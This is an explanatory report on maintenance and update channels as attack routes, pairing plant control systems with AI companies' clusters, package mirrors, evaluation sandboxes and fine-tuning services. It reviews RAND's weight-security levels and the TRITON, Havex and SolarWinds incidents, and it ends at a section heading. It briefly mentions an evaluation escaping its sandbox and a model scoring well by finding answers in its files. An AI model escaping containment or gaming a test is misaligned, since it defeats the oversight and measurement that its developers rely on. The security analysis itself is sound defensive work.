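# Maintenance, evaluation and fine-tuning tools as routes of attack on frontier AI models

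## Maintenance access in a plant and in an AI company

A maintenance channel is any route by which authorised people or software inspect, update, test or reconfigure a protected system. In a chemical plant, it might be the laptop an engineer uses to reprogram a valve controller, or the connection the manufacturer uses to diagnose a fault from another country. In a company that trains frontier AI models, it might be the console that runs the computing cluster, the server that distributes software packages, or the program that tests a new model before release. Neither organisation could run for long without these channels.

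Attackers want maintenance tools for much the same reason that engineers do. A controller or a computing cluster accepts instructions from its maintenance tools by design, so an intruder who takes over a tool can issue instructions that the system will trust, with privileges that ordinary users never get. According to *Engineering Workstation Compromise*, a since-retired entry in the catalogue of attack techniques published by the US non-profit MITRE, an intruder on an engineering workstation (the computer from which engineers program and diagnose industrial controllers) may also gain control of other control-system applications.

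Plant operators often cannot switch off remote maintenance access. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute's handbook on computers that run physical equipment, describes plants as often heavily dependent on remote maintenance providers. A plant may need those providers to restore essential operations, so the vendor may have to get in just when the operator would most like to cut every outside connection. Sometimes only one vendor can service the equipment, and its licence terms may forbid the owner to add third-party security software. Plant equipment is also slow to be replaced, commonly staying in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers.

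### The plant

The lowest level of a plant's control system is a loop in which a sensor measures a quantity such as pressure, a controller compares the reading with a target, and an actuator such as a valve moves in response. NIST counts remote diagnostic and maintenance tools as a normal part of such a system, along with the control loops and the operators' screens.

An intruder from the internet would usually reach the business network first, where staff read email and browse the web. NIST recommends a separate network for the plant, with a buffer zone so that no traffic passes directly between the two. But companies often keep some connection open to save money and to use plant data elsewhere in the business.

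Plant engineers program controllers from an engineering workstation. MITRE's *OT Engineering Workstation* notes that this machine may also carry files between the controllers and other networks, so a machine with great power over the process may regularly handle material from outside. Plants with no remote access can still have a maintenance channel, because staff may bring in a mobile workstation instead. MITRE (2023) points out that such a machine can link many networks, including "air gapped" ones that have no connection to anything else.

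The workstation sends instructions to the controller. Many controllers have a physical key switch with one position for programming and another for running, and NIST advises operators to leave the switch in the running position and remove the key. Anyone who wants to change the program then has to go to the controller's cabinet in person.

A plant's safety instrumented system is a control system, separate from the ordinary controls, that brings the plant to a safe state when readings become dangerous. Designers used to keep it physically apart from everything else. Some newer designs let it exchange data with the main control system, which gives operators a better view but reduces the separation. Engineers have to program the safety system too, so it has its own maintenance channel. In the TRITON case, attackers reprogrammed a plant's safety controllers from an engineering workstation.

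Plants need maintenance connections, so current advice is to limit them. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies from six other countries, tells operators to open connections only for as long as the work needs them and to administer equipment from dedicated, hardened workstations where possible. An outside vendor should connect to an intermediary in the buffer zone, which relays and records the session, so that the equipment is never exposed to the internet. The NCSC also asks owners to record, before they build a connection, whether it would make the plant harder to isolate during an incident.

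### The AI developer

AI companies publish far less about their internal layout, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) accepts that much of their security planning cannot responsibly be shared. It does name five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research on trained models, use inside the company, the public interface for customer requests, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

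An AI company trains its models on a cluster of specialised processors. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The cluster also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training and need the same protection as the final version. Administrators use a console to start jobs, grant accounts and restore checkpoints, so the console is the company's closest equivalent to a plant's engineering workstation.

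The cluster also uses a lot of outside software. The training pipeline consists of data, code, packages and machines, and many of the packages are public. A package mirror is an internal server that supplies copies of these packages, so the machines don't need to connect directly to the internet. The mirror controls where packages come from but does not establish whether a given package is safe.

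Once a model exists, people test and modify it. An evaluation harness gives the model tasks and tools, runs it and scores the result. This normally happens inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching other systems. Rules or devices called outbound controls limit what may leave the sandbox's network and where it may go. A fine-tuning service trains the provider's model further on a customer's data. Outside testers, including government institutes, examine some models before release and need some form of access to do so.

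These channels are also hard to close, though more for commercial reasons than physical ones. Customers expect a model to be online at all times, which RAND treats as a limit on how far a company can isolate it. Researchers also need to work with the weights. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply over how many people should be authorised to access them. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless that number is cut to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

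An AI company, unlike a plant, can leave a fault unrepaired for the sake of security. RAND's strictest security level forbids staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network that holds the model weights, even to debug a critical production fault, so the service may stay down. For a plant, NIST rules out any security measure that impairs safety.

### Pairing the parts

If maintenance access creates the same kind of exposure in a plant and an AI company, parts that do the same job should fail in similar ways and benefit from similar safeguards. The pairs below match parts by function.

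| Function | In a plant | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Administer the core machines | Engineering workstation | Cluster administration console |
| Determine how the system behaves | Controller program | Model weights |
| Bring in new code | Vendor update | Software package from the mirror |
| Let an outside party make changes | Vendor's remote maintenance connection | Fine-tuning service |
| Check the system | Security assessment or penetration test | Evaluation harness, run by staff or outside testers |
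| Limit the harm when something fails | Safety instrumented system | Sandbox and outbound controls |

Each pair in the table is a hypothesis to check against the documented cases. A pair holds up if the same kind of trust led to the same kind of failure in both the plant and the AI company, but not if the two only look alike in a diagram.

Some rows look stronger than others. The testing row has good support on the plant side. NIST suggests running penetration tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, on a replica or simulation of the plant, and asks for extra care to keep a test on a neighbouring network from spreading into the plant. A sandbox addresses the same concern. The fine-tuning row fits less well because a plant's vendor accesses equipment that the customer owns, whereas a fine-tuning customer has limited access to a model that the vendor owns. The last row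 is probably the weakest, because a safety instrumented system has its own sensors and acts when the process becomes dangerous, while a sandbox only isolates a program and does not detect danger.

### What an attacker can damage

Safeguards in a plant protect a physical process, but an AI company has at least three different things to protect, and a safeguard for one may not protect the others at all.

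The first is the secrecy of the weights. A thief can copy them without affecting the original, and the owner cannot take the copy back. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model, without restrictions or monitoring, would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). According to the same study, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked permanently.

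Someone who alters the training data, code or weights can change how a model behaves without moving anything off the company's network, so a control that monitors for large outbound transfers would not detect the change.

Evaluations also raise concerns about containment and validity. Containment means that whatever the model does during a test stays inside the test. It failed in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, when an evaluation reached outside systems. Validity means that the score reflects what the model can do and how it tends to act. A perfectly contained test can still produce a worthless score, for instance if the model finds the answers in its working files.

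According to NIST, plant operators typically put safety first, and integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality. The best-developed public framework for AI companies is instead about confidentiality.

### RAND's two frameworks

That framework is *Securing AI Model Weights*, and much of the vocabulary in which companies and governments now discuss AI security comes from it. RAND catalogued 38 attack vectors, or ways to advance towards stealing a model's weights, in nine categories:

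- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Maintenance channels fall under several categories of attack rather than having their own. The clearest fit is supply chain attacks, which cover the services and equipment a company uses, the outside code it includes in its software, and vendors with access to its information.

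The study then defines five security levels by the attacker that a system at each level could probably stop. The resources listed for each attacker are rough upper bounds for a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them in full.

| Level | Attacker | People, time and budget | One requirement new at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
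| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Staff reach weights only through interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave weight storage |
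| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND puts insiders at the same security level as criminal gangs, SL3, because insiders already have access, even though they have far less money and skill. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. In mid-2024 RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5, and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

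To assign safeguards to security levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion) and gave each vector a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. As a starting rule, a safeguard against a vector belongs at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. Each score estimates how likely a single operation is to succeed at that step against an average technology company with only basic defences. The scores are not strict averages, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and RAND calls the result a "center of mass" of opinion. The experts largely agreed on ordinary digital attacks but much less on supply chains, physical access and human intelligence. The disagreement on supply chains matters here because many maintenance channels are part of them.

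The scores do not predict how often attacks will happen or rate any particular company. RAND describes the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their extension, also at RAND, on 20 July 2026. It covers algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party. The new list has 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Six of the vectors are specific to insights, such as drawing out an employee in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The rest of the list changed too. Password cracking and model distillation, for example, no longer appear as separate entries, and some other entries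 are new, so the higher count is weak evidence that the danger has grown.

Five insight security levels match the same five classes of attacker and build on the levels for weights. A company may reasonably choose different levels for the two, such as the fourth for weights and the second for insights. The central safeguard is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people or machines hold all of it. Twenty experts took part. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out what protecting a given insight from a given attacker would probably require, and leave the company to decide whether the insight is worth the effort.

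The experts rated several routes relevant to maintenance channels as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and compromised software packages. These routes work mostly because of lapses by the defender.

Both frameworks focus on confidentiality. RAND leaves out the poisoning of training data and the integrity and availability of models, and the 2026 extension covers integrity only where it affects secrecy. Neither is meant to grade the containment or validity of evaluations. Some of their safeguards would still help. SL3 calls for frequent checks of systems against a known-good configuration, and SL4 calls for a strict list of permitted applications, especially in sandboxes. A company that reached SL4 would have shown that its weights are hard to steal, but it would need separate evidence that an outsider could not alter its next training run and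 that its next test would stay inside the sandbox.

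## TRITON: safety controllers reprogrammed from an engineering workstation

In 2017, intruders took over an engineering workstation at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and used it to load their own code into the plant's safety controllers. They aimed to compromise the integrity of the safety system, a kind of harm that RAND's frameworks for AI companies mostly leave out. The security company FireEye named the malware TRITON, though others call it TRISIS or HatMan.

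E&E News, an energy news service, identified the plant in 2019 as Petro Rabigh, a refining and chemical complex on the Red Sea that began as a joint venture between Saudi Aramco and Japan's Sumitomo Chemical. Much of the public information about the attack comes from Julian Gutmanis, an investigator who responded to it, and from an indictment that US prosecutors unsealed in 2022, which does not name the plant.

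### From the business network to the workstation

The indictment dates the first intrusion to May 2017, on the company's business network, but does not explain how the intruders got in, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. They may have arrived much earlier. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reported that Rob Lee, founder of the security company Dragos, said they had been inside since 2014.

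A buffer zone was meant to separate the business network from the plant. Gutmanis said the plant's design was secure on paper, but the firewall in the buffer zone was insecurely configured. The intruders crossed the buffer zone and reached the historian, a server that stores past readings from plant equipment. From there, they used stolen credentials to connect to an engineering workstation that had access to the safety controllers. They installed a backdoor so they could return, and studied how the workstation and the controllers communicated.

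Engineers at many sites use a similar route every day. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) describes a common arrangement in which an engineer logs in from an office computer to an intermediary machine in the buffer zone, and from there opens a remote session on the plant's network. Anyone who steals the engineer's credentials gets the same access. An intermediary, which the NCSC also recommends for vendors, can do little to stop an intruder who logs in as a legitimate user. At Petro Rabigh, Gutmanis's team found remote sessions running from the business network to the engineering workstations.

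The arrangement is riskier still when the safety controllers share a network with the ordinary controls, because an attacker can then reach both by the same route. *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (Chemical Processing, 2018), an article by two analysts at the consultancy ARC Advisory Group, says that sharing a network saves on wiring and support, and that the main safety standards then still allowed it.

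The safety controllers belonged to a Schneider Electric product line called Triconex. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis of the malware by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, found that the protocol for programming them required no authentication, although owners could restrict which machines were allowed to connect. So once the intruders had the workstation, the main obstacle left was the physical key switch on the controller.

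### The key switch

Triconex controllers have a key switch and accept new programs only when it is set to "program". NIST advises operators to leave switches of this kind in the running position. The switch is a physical-presence control, because an intruder abroad can steal a password or take over a workstation but cannot turn a key in a cabinet in Saudi Arabia. A change therefore needs both a command from the workstation and a person at the controller, much as two-person approval in an AI company stops one compromised account from acting alone.

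At Petro Rabigh, staff had left several keys in "program" while the plant was running. According to the indictment, the intruders found that some controllers would not accept new code until someone turned the key, and they installed the malware on others that were already in "program". E&E News reported that they compromised at least six controllers but could overwrite only those left in "program". As far as anyone has reported, the switch blocked new code wherever staff had set it to "run".

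Nobody has publicly established why the keys were in the wrong position. The podcast Darknet Diaries reported that the walk from the control room to the controllers took about ten minutes, and its host guessed that laziness was the reason. Keeping the keys out of "program" meant that an engineer had to make that walk whenever a change was needed. Leaving them in "program" had no visible drawback, since the plant ran normally either way. A plant can fall into this habit without anyone deciding to give up the protection.

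The ARC analysts saw the key switches left in "program" as a failure of change management, the procedures by which a plant approves, records and closes out each modification. They argued that the operators' screens should have shown that a key was in "program". They thought it very likely, though not certain, that the correct key position would have stopped the attack.

The key switch controls whether a program can be loaded, but offers little protection once a malicious program is in place. CISA found that a compromised controller would go on accepting the attacker's commands whatever the position of the key. Turning the key back from "program" could therefore have left an intruder in control, so an operator who finds a key in that position also needs to check what the controller is running.

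### Two shutdowns

On a Saturday evening in June 2017, when few staff were at work, the intruders installed the first version of the malware on a controller. It failed, and within minutes the safety system shut down part of the plant. Staff removed the controller's main processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory in California. The laboratory found no fault, and the plant restarted.

Gutmanis later called this a missed opportunity. CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) reported his complaint that the June investigation covered mechanics and engineering but not security. Schneider replied in a statement to Dark Reading that its staff had not been on site, the customer had not suspected an attack, and the processors' memory had cleared when they lost power. But E&E News reported that Schneider specialists did run tests at the plant.

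Schneider's point about the memory is consistent with CISA's finding that a full reset erased the malware's changes to the controller, so the laboratory may have had nothing left to find. But the workstation and the network were still at the plant, where Gutmanis said the intruders ran programs several times between the two shutdowns. A security investigation in June would have had a reasonable chance of finding the intruders.

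They used the time to collect more credentials from the historian and install an updated version of the malware, customised for the plant's model of controller. Within hours it had copied itself to other controllers. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, part of the complex shut down again. (Dark Reading gives the date as 7 August, but Darknet Diaries describes a Friday night, which fits the 4th.) The control room staff saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor.

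The malware had set off the shutdown. Security Boulevard's *New Triton Malware Framework Attacks Critical Infrastructure* (2017) reports that FireEye's investigators found a failed validation check between redundant units and judged with moderate confidence that the attackers had not meant to stop the plant. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware.

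### Discovery and disclosure

After the second shutdown, engineers searched more widely and found unusual traffic between the business network and the plant's workstations. Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco that included Gutmanis. At first the team could not rule out an insider. Then Gutmanis found the attack tools on an engineering workstation. He thought the intruders had grown complacent after so long in the network. The company's antivirus software had also flagged a password-stealing tool.

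The intruders noticed the investigation in mid-August and began deleting their tools from the workstations. When the company changed passwords and began sending login codes by text message, the intruders altered the phone numbers on some accounts to capture the codes. Several weeks after the shutdown, according to the indictment, they broke into a file server to learn how the company had responded.

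Very little of this was public at the time. On 14 August a Saudi financial news site reported that Petro Rabigh had solved a "brief outage". The company hired FireEye, and Schneider analysed the malware in parallel. Dragos obtained a sample in mid-November and warned its customers and the US government, but held back its public report until someone else had disclosed the attack. FireEye did so on 14 December, without naming the plant. FireEye's report, quoted in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017), already described the route through the engineering workstation.

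More than four months passed between the August shutdown and the first public warning. During that time, most owners of the same equipment had no particular reason to check their key switches. Dragos defended its silence by saying that plants benefit from time to respond before a threat attracts public attention, but this helps only the plants that get a private warning.

### Why attack a safety system?

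Petro Rabigh's safety controllers covered sulphur recovery and burner management. Gutmanis said the worst case was a release of hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas.

The ARC analysts thought an attacker would target a safety system only to shut a plant down or to stop it from shutting down safely. A shutdown is easier to cause through the ordinary controls, so they concluded that the intruders probably wanted to prevent a safe shutdown.

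Dragos was more cautious and thought an attack on a safety system was more likely to cause a shutdown than physical damage, which requires far more knowledge. An attacker would have to know which process would become dangerous without its automatic protection, and whether another of the plant's layers of protection, such as a mechanical device, would still prevent an accident.

The intruders' later conduct favours ARC's reading in this case. After the plant shut down in June, they spent two more months improving the malware, which they probably would not have done if they had only wanted a shutdown. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, they designed it so that the plant could run unsafely while appearing to operate normally. They also had access to the ordinary control system, so they might eventually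 have created a dangerous condition and disabled the response to it, though nobody outside the group knows whether they had decided to.

Tampering with a safety controller can also be hard to detect. An ordinary controller acts all the time, so operators may notice if it behaves strangely, but a safety controller mostly monitors the plant and does nothing visible until conditions become dangerous. If an intruder has disabled it without causing a fault, operators may not find out until an emergency.

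Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, was an earlier attack of this kind. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's nuclear enrichment plant in Natanz after infecting computers that ran the Siemens software engineers used to program the centrifuges' controllers. Through that software, it altered the controllers' code and hid the changes from engineers who used the same software to inspect it. TRITON also reprogrammed controllers from an engineering workstation. CISA lists Stuxnet among TRITON's forerunners, but describes TRITON's ability to control a safety system remotely as "nearly unprecedented".

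### What the fail-safe design achieved

Engineers design safety controllers on the assumption that parts will fail. A Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on the output in every cycle. If one processor's output differs from that of the other two, the controller takes it out of service. If the controller is no longer reliable, its outputs go to a preset safe state, which usually stops the process.

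Twice at Petro Rabigh, the malware caused a fault and the controllers stopped the process instead of continuing in an unknown condition. Nobody has reported an injury or a toxic release. The August shutdown led the company to investigate, which exposed the intruders.

But the design protected the plant only because the malware was faulty, and Gutmanis said the company "got lucky". Voting works well against accidental faults, which rarely affect all three processors in the same way at once, but it is much weaker against a bad program that all three run correctly, because their outputs will then match. A version of TRITON without the bugs might have stayed in the controllers unnoticed.

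The cause was not clear from the shutdowns alone. In June the plant treated the same kind of event as an equipment problem, and the intruders remained in its systems. Even a safe shutdown is expensive, and Gutmanis said each outage lasted about a week. Dragos warned that an attacker could exploit operators' caution, because when a safety system trips for no physical reason, operators are unsure whether to trust it and may keep the plant closed while they find out.

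### Changes to equipment and advice

In December 2017, Schneider told customers to keep the key in the "program" position only while configuring the controller, and to remove and secure it, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gave the same advice and added that operators' screens should show an alarm whenever a key was in "program".

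Schneider and the US government also found two flaws in the controller's firmware, the software built into the device. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, says the malware targeted them. Dragos had written earlier, in its first report, that the malware relied on no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products. Schneider fixed the problem in a version released in June 2018 and urged customers to move to a newer controller with stronger security. It also offered to check data from customers' controllers for signs of the malware, but from February 2019 it required a support contract for this service.

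Most of the official advice corresponds to something that had gone wrong at Petro Rabigh.

| Safeguard | Recommended by | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Connect safety workstations only to the safety network | ICS-CERT, FBI | Intruders reached a workstation from the business network |
| Show an alarm while a key is in "program" | ICS-CERT, FBI | Controllers ran in "program" without anyone intervening |
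| Put key positions under change management and audit the keys | FBI | Staff did not return the keys to "run" |
| Upgrade older controllers | ICS-CERT, FBI | Firmware flaws let the malware take control |

The alarm and the audit are more useful than another reminder to turn the key, because a reminder relies on the same daily discipline that had already failed. An alarm alerts people who can correct the mistake. Isolating the workstation is less convenient, since an engineer must go to the safety workstation to change a program. Dragos thought this acceptable because safety programs should change much less often than ordinary ones.

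Three US agencies went further in CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), telling plants not to let vendors connect their own devices to the control network at all. A plant that depends on a vendor for repairs would find this hard to follow unless it can supply a clean machine for the vendor to use.

### Attribution, sanctions and charges

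Early suspicion fell on Iran, partly because investigators found signs that an Iranian-linked group had probed the same company. In October 2018, FireEye instead linked the intrusion to TsNIIKhM, a Russian government research institute in Moscow. FireEye said it had high confidence in that link but no specific evidence that the institute had built TRITON.

The US Treasury went further and sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*. The Treasury held the institute responsible for building the customised tools used in the attack, according to the Reuters journalist Raphael Satter.

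In March 2022, prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute, with three counts. The two most serious, conspiring to damage an energy facility and attempting to do so, each carry up to 20 years in prison. The US government offered up to $10 million for information in the case. CyberScoop reported that the Treasury later sanctioned Gladkikh and the institute's director and deputy director. The charges are allegations, and Gladkikh is presumed innocent unless a court finds otherwise.

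The group remained active after FireEye's public report. Prosecutors allege that between February and July 2018, the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them. In April 2019, FireEye reported an intrusion by the same attacker at another critical infrastructure site. According to CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team for EU institutions, the intruder had spent almost a year in that network before reaching the safety system's engineering workstation. A plant with good monitoring would have had many months to detect the intruder.

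### Did plants change their practice?

The change in advice is well documented, but there is very little evidence that plants followed it. There appears to be no public survey or audit of how many plants moved their safety workstations to a separate network, or of how often controller keys are left in the wrong position.

In March 2022, nearly four years after Schneider released the fix, the FBI warned that older versions of the controller remained in use and were vulnerable to a similar attack. It did not say how many were in use. Such slow replacement is unsurprising because plant equipment stays in service for a long time. The controller at Petro Rabigh was about ten years old.

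In 2020, CISA's *Schneider Electric Triconex TriStation and Tricon Communication Module*, an advisory on older Triconex products, again recommended isolating safety networks and setting an alarm for when a controller's key is in the "program" position. The FBI repeated both recommendations in 2022. The repetition is only weak evidence that plants had ignored the advice, since agencies often carry standard recommendations from one notice to the next. The key's position is harder to track than a firmware version, which can be looked up in an inventory. It can change in a single shift, so a plant that passed an inspection in January might have a controller open to reprogramming in February.

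## Havex, SolarWinds and pacemaker programmers: software updates as a way in

Schneider fixed the firmware flaws behind TRITON by releasing a new version, but each plant then had to install it, and years later some had not. Most fixes reach customers through an update channel, the path by which a vendor delivers new software or firmware to installed equipment. Because customers trust the vendor, they let this outside code run on their machines, often with high privileges. An attacker who gets harmful code into an update can reach many customers at once without breaking into each one.

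In the Havex campaign of 2013–14, attackers replaced finished files on vendors' websites. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, they altered a product while the vendor was building it. In 2018, Medtronic, which makes pacemakers, shut down a network update route after researchers showed that the equipment receiving the updates did not check them properly. No attack is known in that case.

### How an update travels

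Developers write source code and store it in a repository that records each change. A build system, usually automated, turns that code and any outside packages into files a computer can run. The vendor signs these files and puts them on a server, and the customer downloads and installs them.

Code signing links the finished file to its vendor. The vendor's computer calculates a hash, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a private key that only the vendor should hold. The customer's machine can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate authority, a company that verifies the identity of software publishers, issues a certificate that ties the public key to the vendor's name, and can revoke it if something goes wrong.

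| Step | Possible check | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Colleagues review each change | Reviewers found no problem in the recorded code | Whether the released program matches that code |
| Build | Build the program in separate environments and compare the results | No single environment altered the program | Whether the source code or a shared package was already harmful |
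| Signing | Vendor signs the finished file | The file came from someone with access to the key and has not changed since | What happened before signing |
| Distribution | Encrypted connection to the vendor's server | The customer reached the right server and nobody altered the file on the way | Whether the server held the right file |
| Installation | Customer's machine refuses any file without a valid signature | The vendor's signature matches this exact file | Whether the vendor signed something harmful |

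An encrypted connection can deliver a harmful file perfectly intact, and a signature is no use if the customer's machine never checks it.

### Havex: altered files on vendors' websites

Havex is malware that gives an attacker remote access to a computer. Security companies call the group behind it Dragonfly or Energetic Bear. According to Symantec's *Dragonfly Threat Against Western Energy Suppliers* (2014), the group sent phishing emails to seven organisations between February and June 2013, then began compromising energy-related websites to infect their visitors. The group also replaced installers on the download pages of at least three companies that supplied industrial customers.

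*Full Disclosure of Havex Trojans*, published in October 2014 by the network security company Netresec, identified the vendors and collected what they and Symantec had reported.

| Vendor | Altered software | Time on the website | Reported downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESA Imaging, Switzerland | Driver for industrial cameras | Six weeks in June and July 2013 | No figure |
| eWON, Belgium | Program for connecting to its remote maintenance service | Ten days in January 2014 | 250 |
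| MB Connect Line, Germany | Three tools, including one for configuration | 16 to 23 April 2014 | No figure |

Netresec lists a different backdoor for the MESA file, though it attributes all three cases to the same group. It also found an altered copy of a second eWON product but could not say how long it had been available.

The attackers could tamper with the vendors' software through their websites, without reaching the build systems. Daavid (2014), in *Havex Hunts For ICS/SCADA Systems*, a post for the security company F-Secure, thought they had broken in through flaws in the software that ran the sites. At eWON, according to The Security Ledger (2014), they uploaded a corrupted installer through the company's content management system, and links to the genuine file then led to the corrupted one. The altered program that F-Secure examined installed normally and left the user with a working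 system, so an engineer would have had little reason to suspect it.

Two of the three vendors supplied remote management software, which made their customers especially useful targets. eWON said the malware could, under restricted conditions, compromise an infected user's login to the company's maintenance service. An attacker with that login might have been able to reach equipment through the customer's own remote connection.

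One component of the malware searched the local network for servers that used OPC, a common standard for exchanging data with industrial equipment, and recorded details of what was connected. CISA's *ICS Focused Malware* (2014) reported no function for controlling or changing that equipment in any version CISA had analysed. In tests, though, the component intermittently crashed several common OPC products, so it could still have disrupted a plant.

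The number of organisations affected by the altered installers is hard to establish. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the group installed malware on more than 17,000 devices, a figure that also includes phishing and compromised websites. The figure of 250 eWON downloads is more specific, but not every download necessarily led to an infection, and one customer may have downloaded a file several times. F-Secure traced some infected systems to particular organisations, mostly in Europe, including two German producers of industrial applications or machines and two French educational institutions.

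The altered files stayed online for one to six weeks, which roughly indicates how long the vendors took to respond. Customers elsewhere waited much longer for a warning. eWON published an incident report in January 2014, but F-Secure did not describe the wider campaign until 23 June, about a year after the first altered file appeared. F-Secure's post and the US advisory did not name the vendors. Netresec published a fuller list after the founder of Digital Bond, an industrial security company, argued that naming the vendors would reach most of the affected equipment owners. As with TRITON, many owners could not check their systems until someone published enough detail.

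CISA advised vendors to sign their software, because a signature helps customers detect tampering and confirm where a file came from. Vendors that did not sign should compare the hashes of files on their public servers with those in their secure repositories, and give the hashes to customers. Routine comparison could have exposed each replacement soon after it happened. Publishing the hash only on the download page is weaker, since an intruder who controls the page may be able to change both the file and the hash.

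CISA also suggested scanning public installers with antivirus software, after finding that most of 16 common products could detect Havex. Security companies already knew about the malware when CISA ran the test, so the result is weak evidence of what a scan would have found in 2013.

In August 2021, a US grand jury indicted three officers of Russia's Federal Security Service over the campaign. Prosecutors allege that the group wanted lasting access to energy companies' networks, which would have let the Russian government damage those systems later if it chose.

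### SolarWinds: a valid signature on altered software

SolarWinds makes Orion, which administrators use to monitor networks and manage the devices on them. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says federal agencies used Orion widely. Orion is a maintenance tool, so an attacker who controlled it could start from a privileged position inside a customer's network.

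In January 2021, SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. The company later found that the intruders had used compromised credentials to study its development systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into Orion. SolarWinds never established how they first got in, but its update about five months after the discovery gave three likely explanations: an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or a trick such as a phishing email.

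The intruders placed a tool in SolarWinds' automated build system that inserted a backdoor, which investigators called SUNBURST, as the system built Orion. They did not change the source code in the repository, so a developer who reviewed it would not have found the backdoor. The harmful code entered builds from 20 February 2020, and SolarWinds released the affected versions between March and June.

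According to CISA, SolarWinds' own process then signed the altered file with the company's certificate. Customers received a file from the right company with a valid signature, and comparing it with SolarWinds' copy would have shown no difference because that copy contained the backdoor too. The checks CISA advised after Havex would have detected a file replaced on the download server, but not one altered before signing.

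SolarWinds first reported that up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version. It later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100. The company has an interest in a low number, and it based its estimate on a sample of network records showing which servers had contacted the attackers. However, SolarWinds said government figures were consistent with the estimate. The victims included nine federal agencies, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022).

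Some customers had downloaded the update without installing it. Others had installed it on servers with no internet access, and SolarWinds concluded that the attackers could not have used the backdoor there because it could not contact them. The lack of outgoing internet connections therefore protected these customers even though they had installed harmful software with a valid signature. Orion may not need to reach arbitrary internet addresses to monitor an internal network, so restricting its outgoing connections could be done with fairly little disruption.

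SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020, nearly ten months after the first malicious builds. FireEye, a SolarWinds customer that had also disclosed TRITON, detected an intrusion into its own systems in November and later told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*.

SolarWinds had already received two customer reports that it later thought might be related to the attack. It investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause. The intruders had removed their code from SolarWinds' systems in June, so an inspection of the build system that autumn might have found nothing.

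CISA issued emergency directives telling federal agencies how to respond. SolarWinds released repaired versions of its software and redesigned its build process. The company began building the software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and comparing the results. An intruder would now have to break into each environment separately and make the same change in all three.

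Comparing the three environments directly addresses the failure of 2020. But the environments, like the voting processors in a Triconex controller, will produce matching results if they all start from the same harmful code, so the comparison still depends on code review and checks of outside packages.

GAO reports that the US government attributed the SolarWinds attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. GAO also found that agencies were often slow to share information, and that some kept too few records to reconstruct what happened. A customer who learns of a bad update months later needs old network logs to find out whether attackers used it.

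### What a valid signature does not prove

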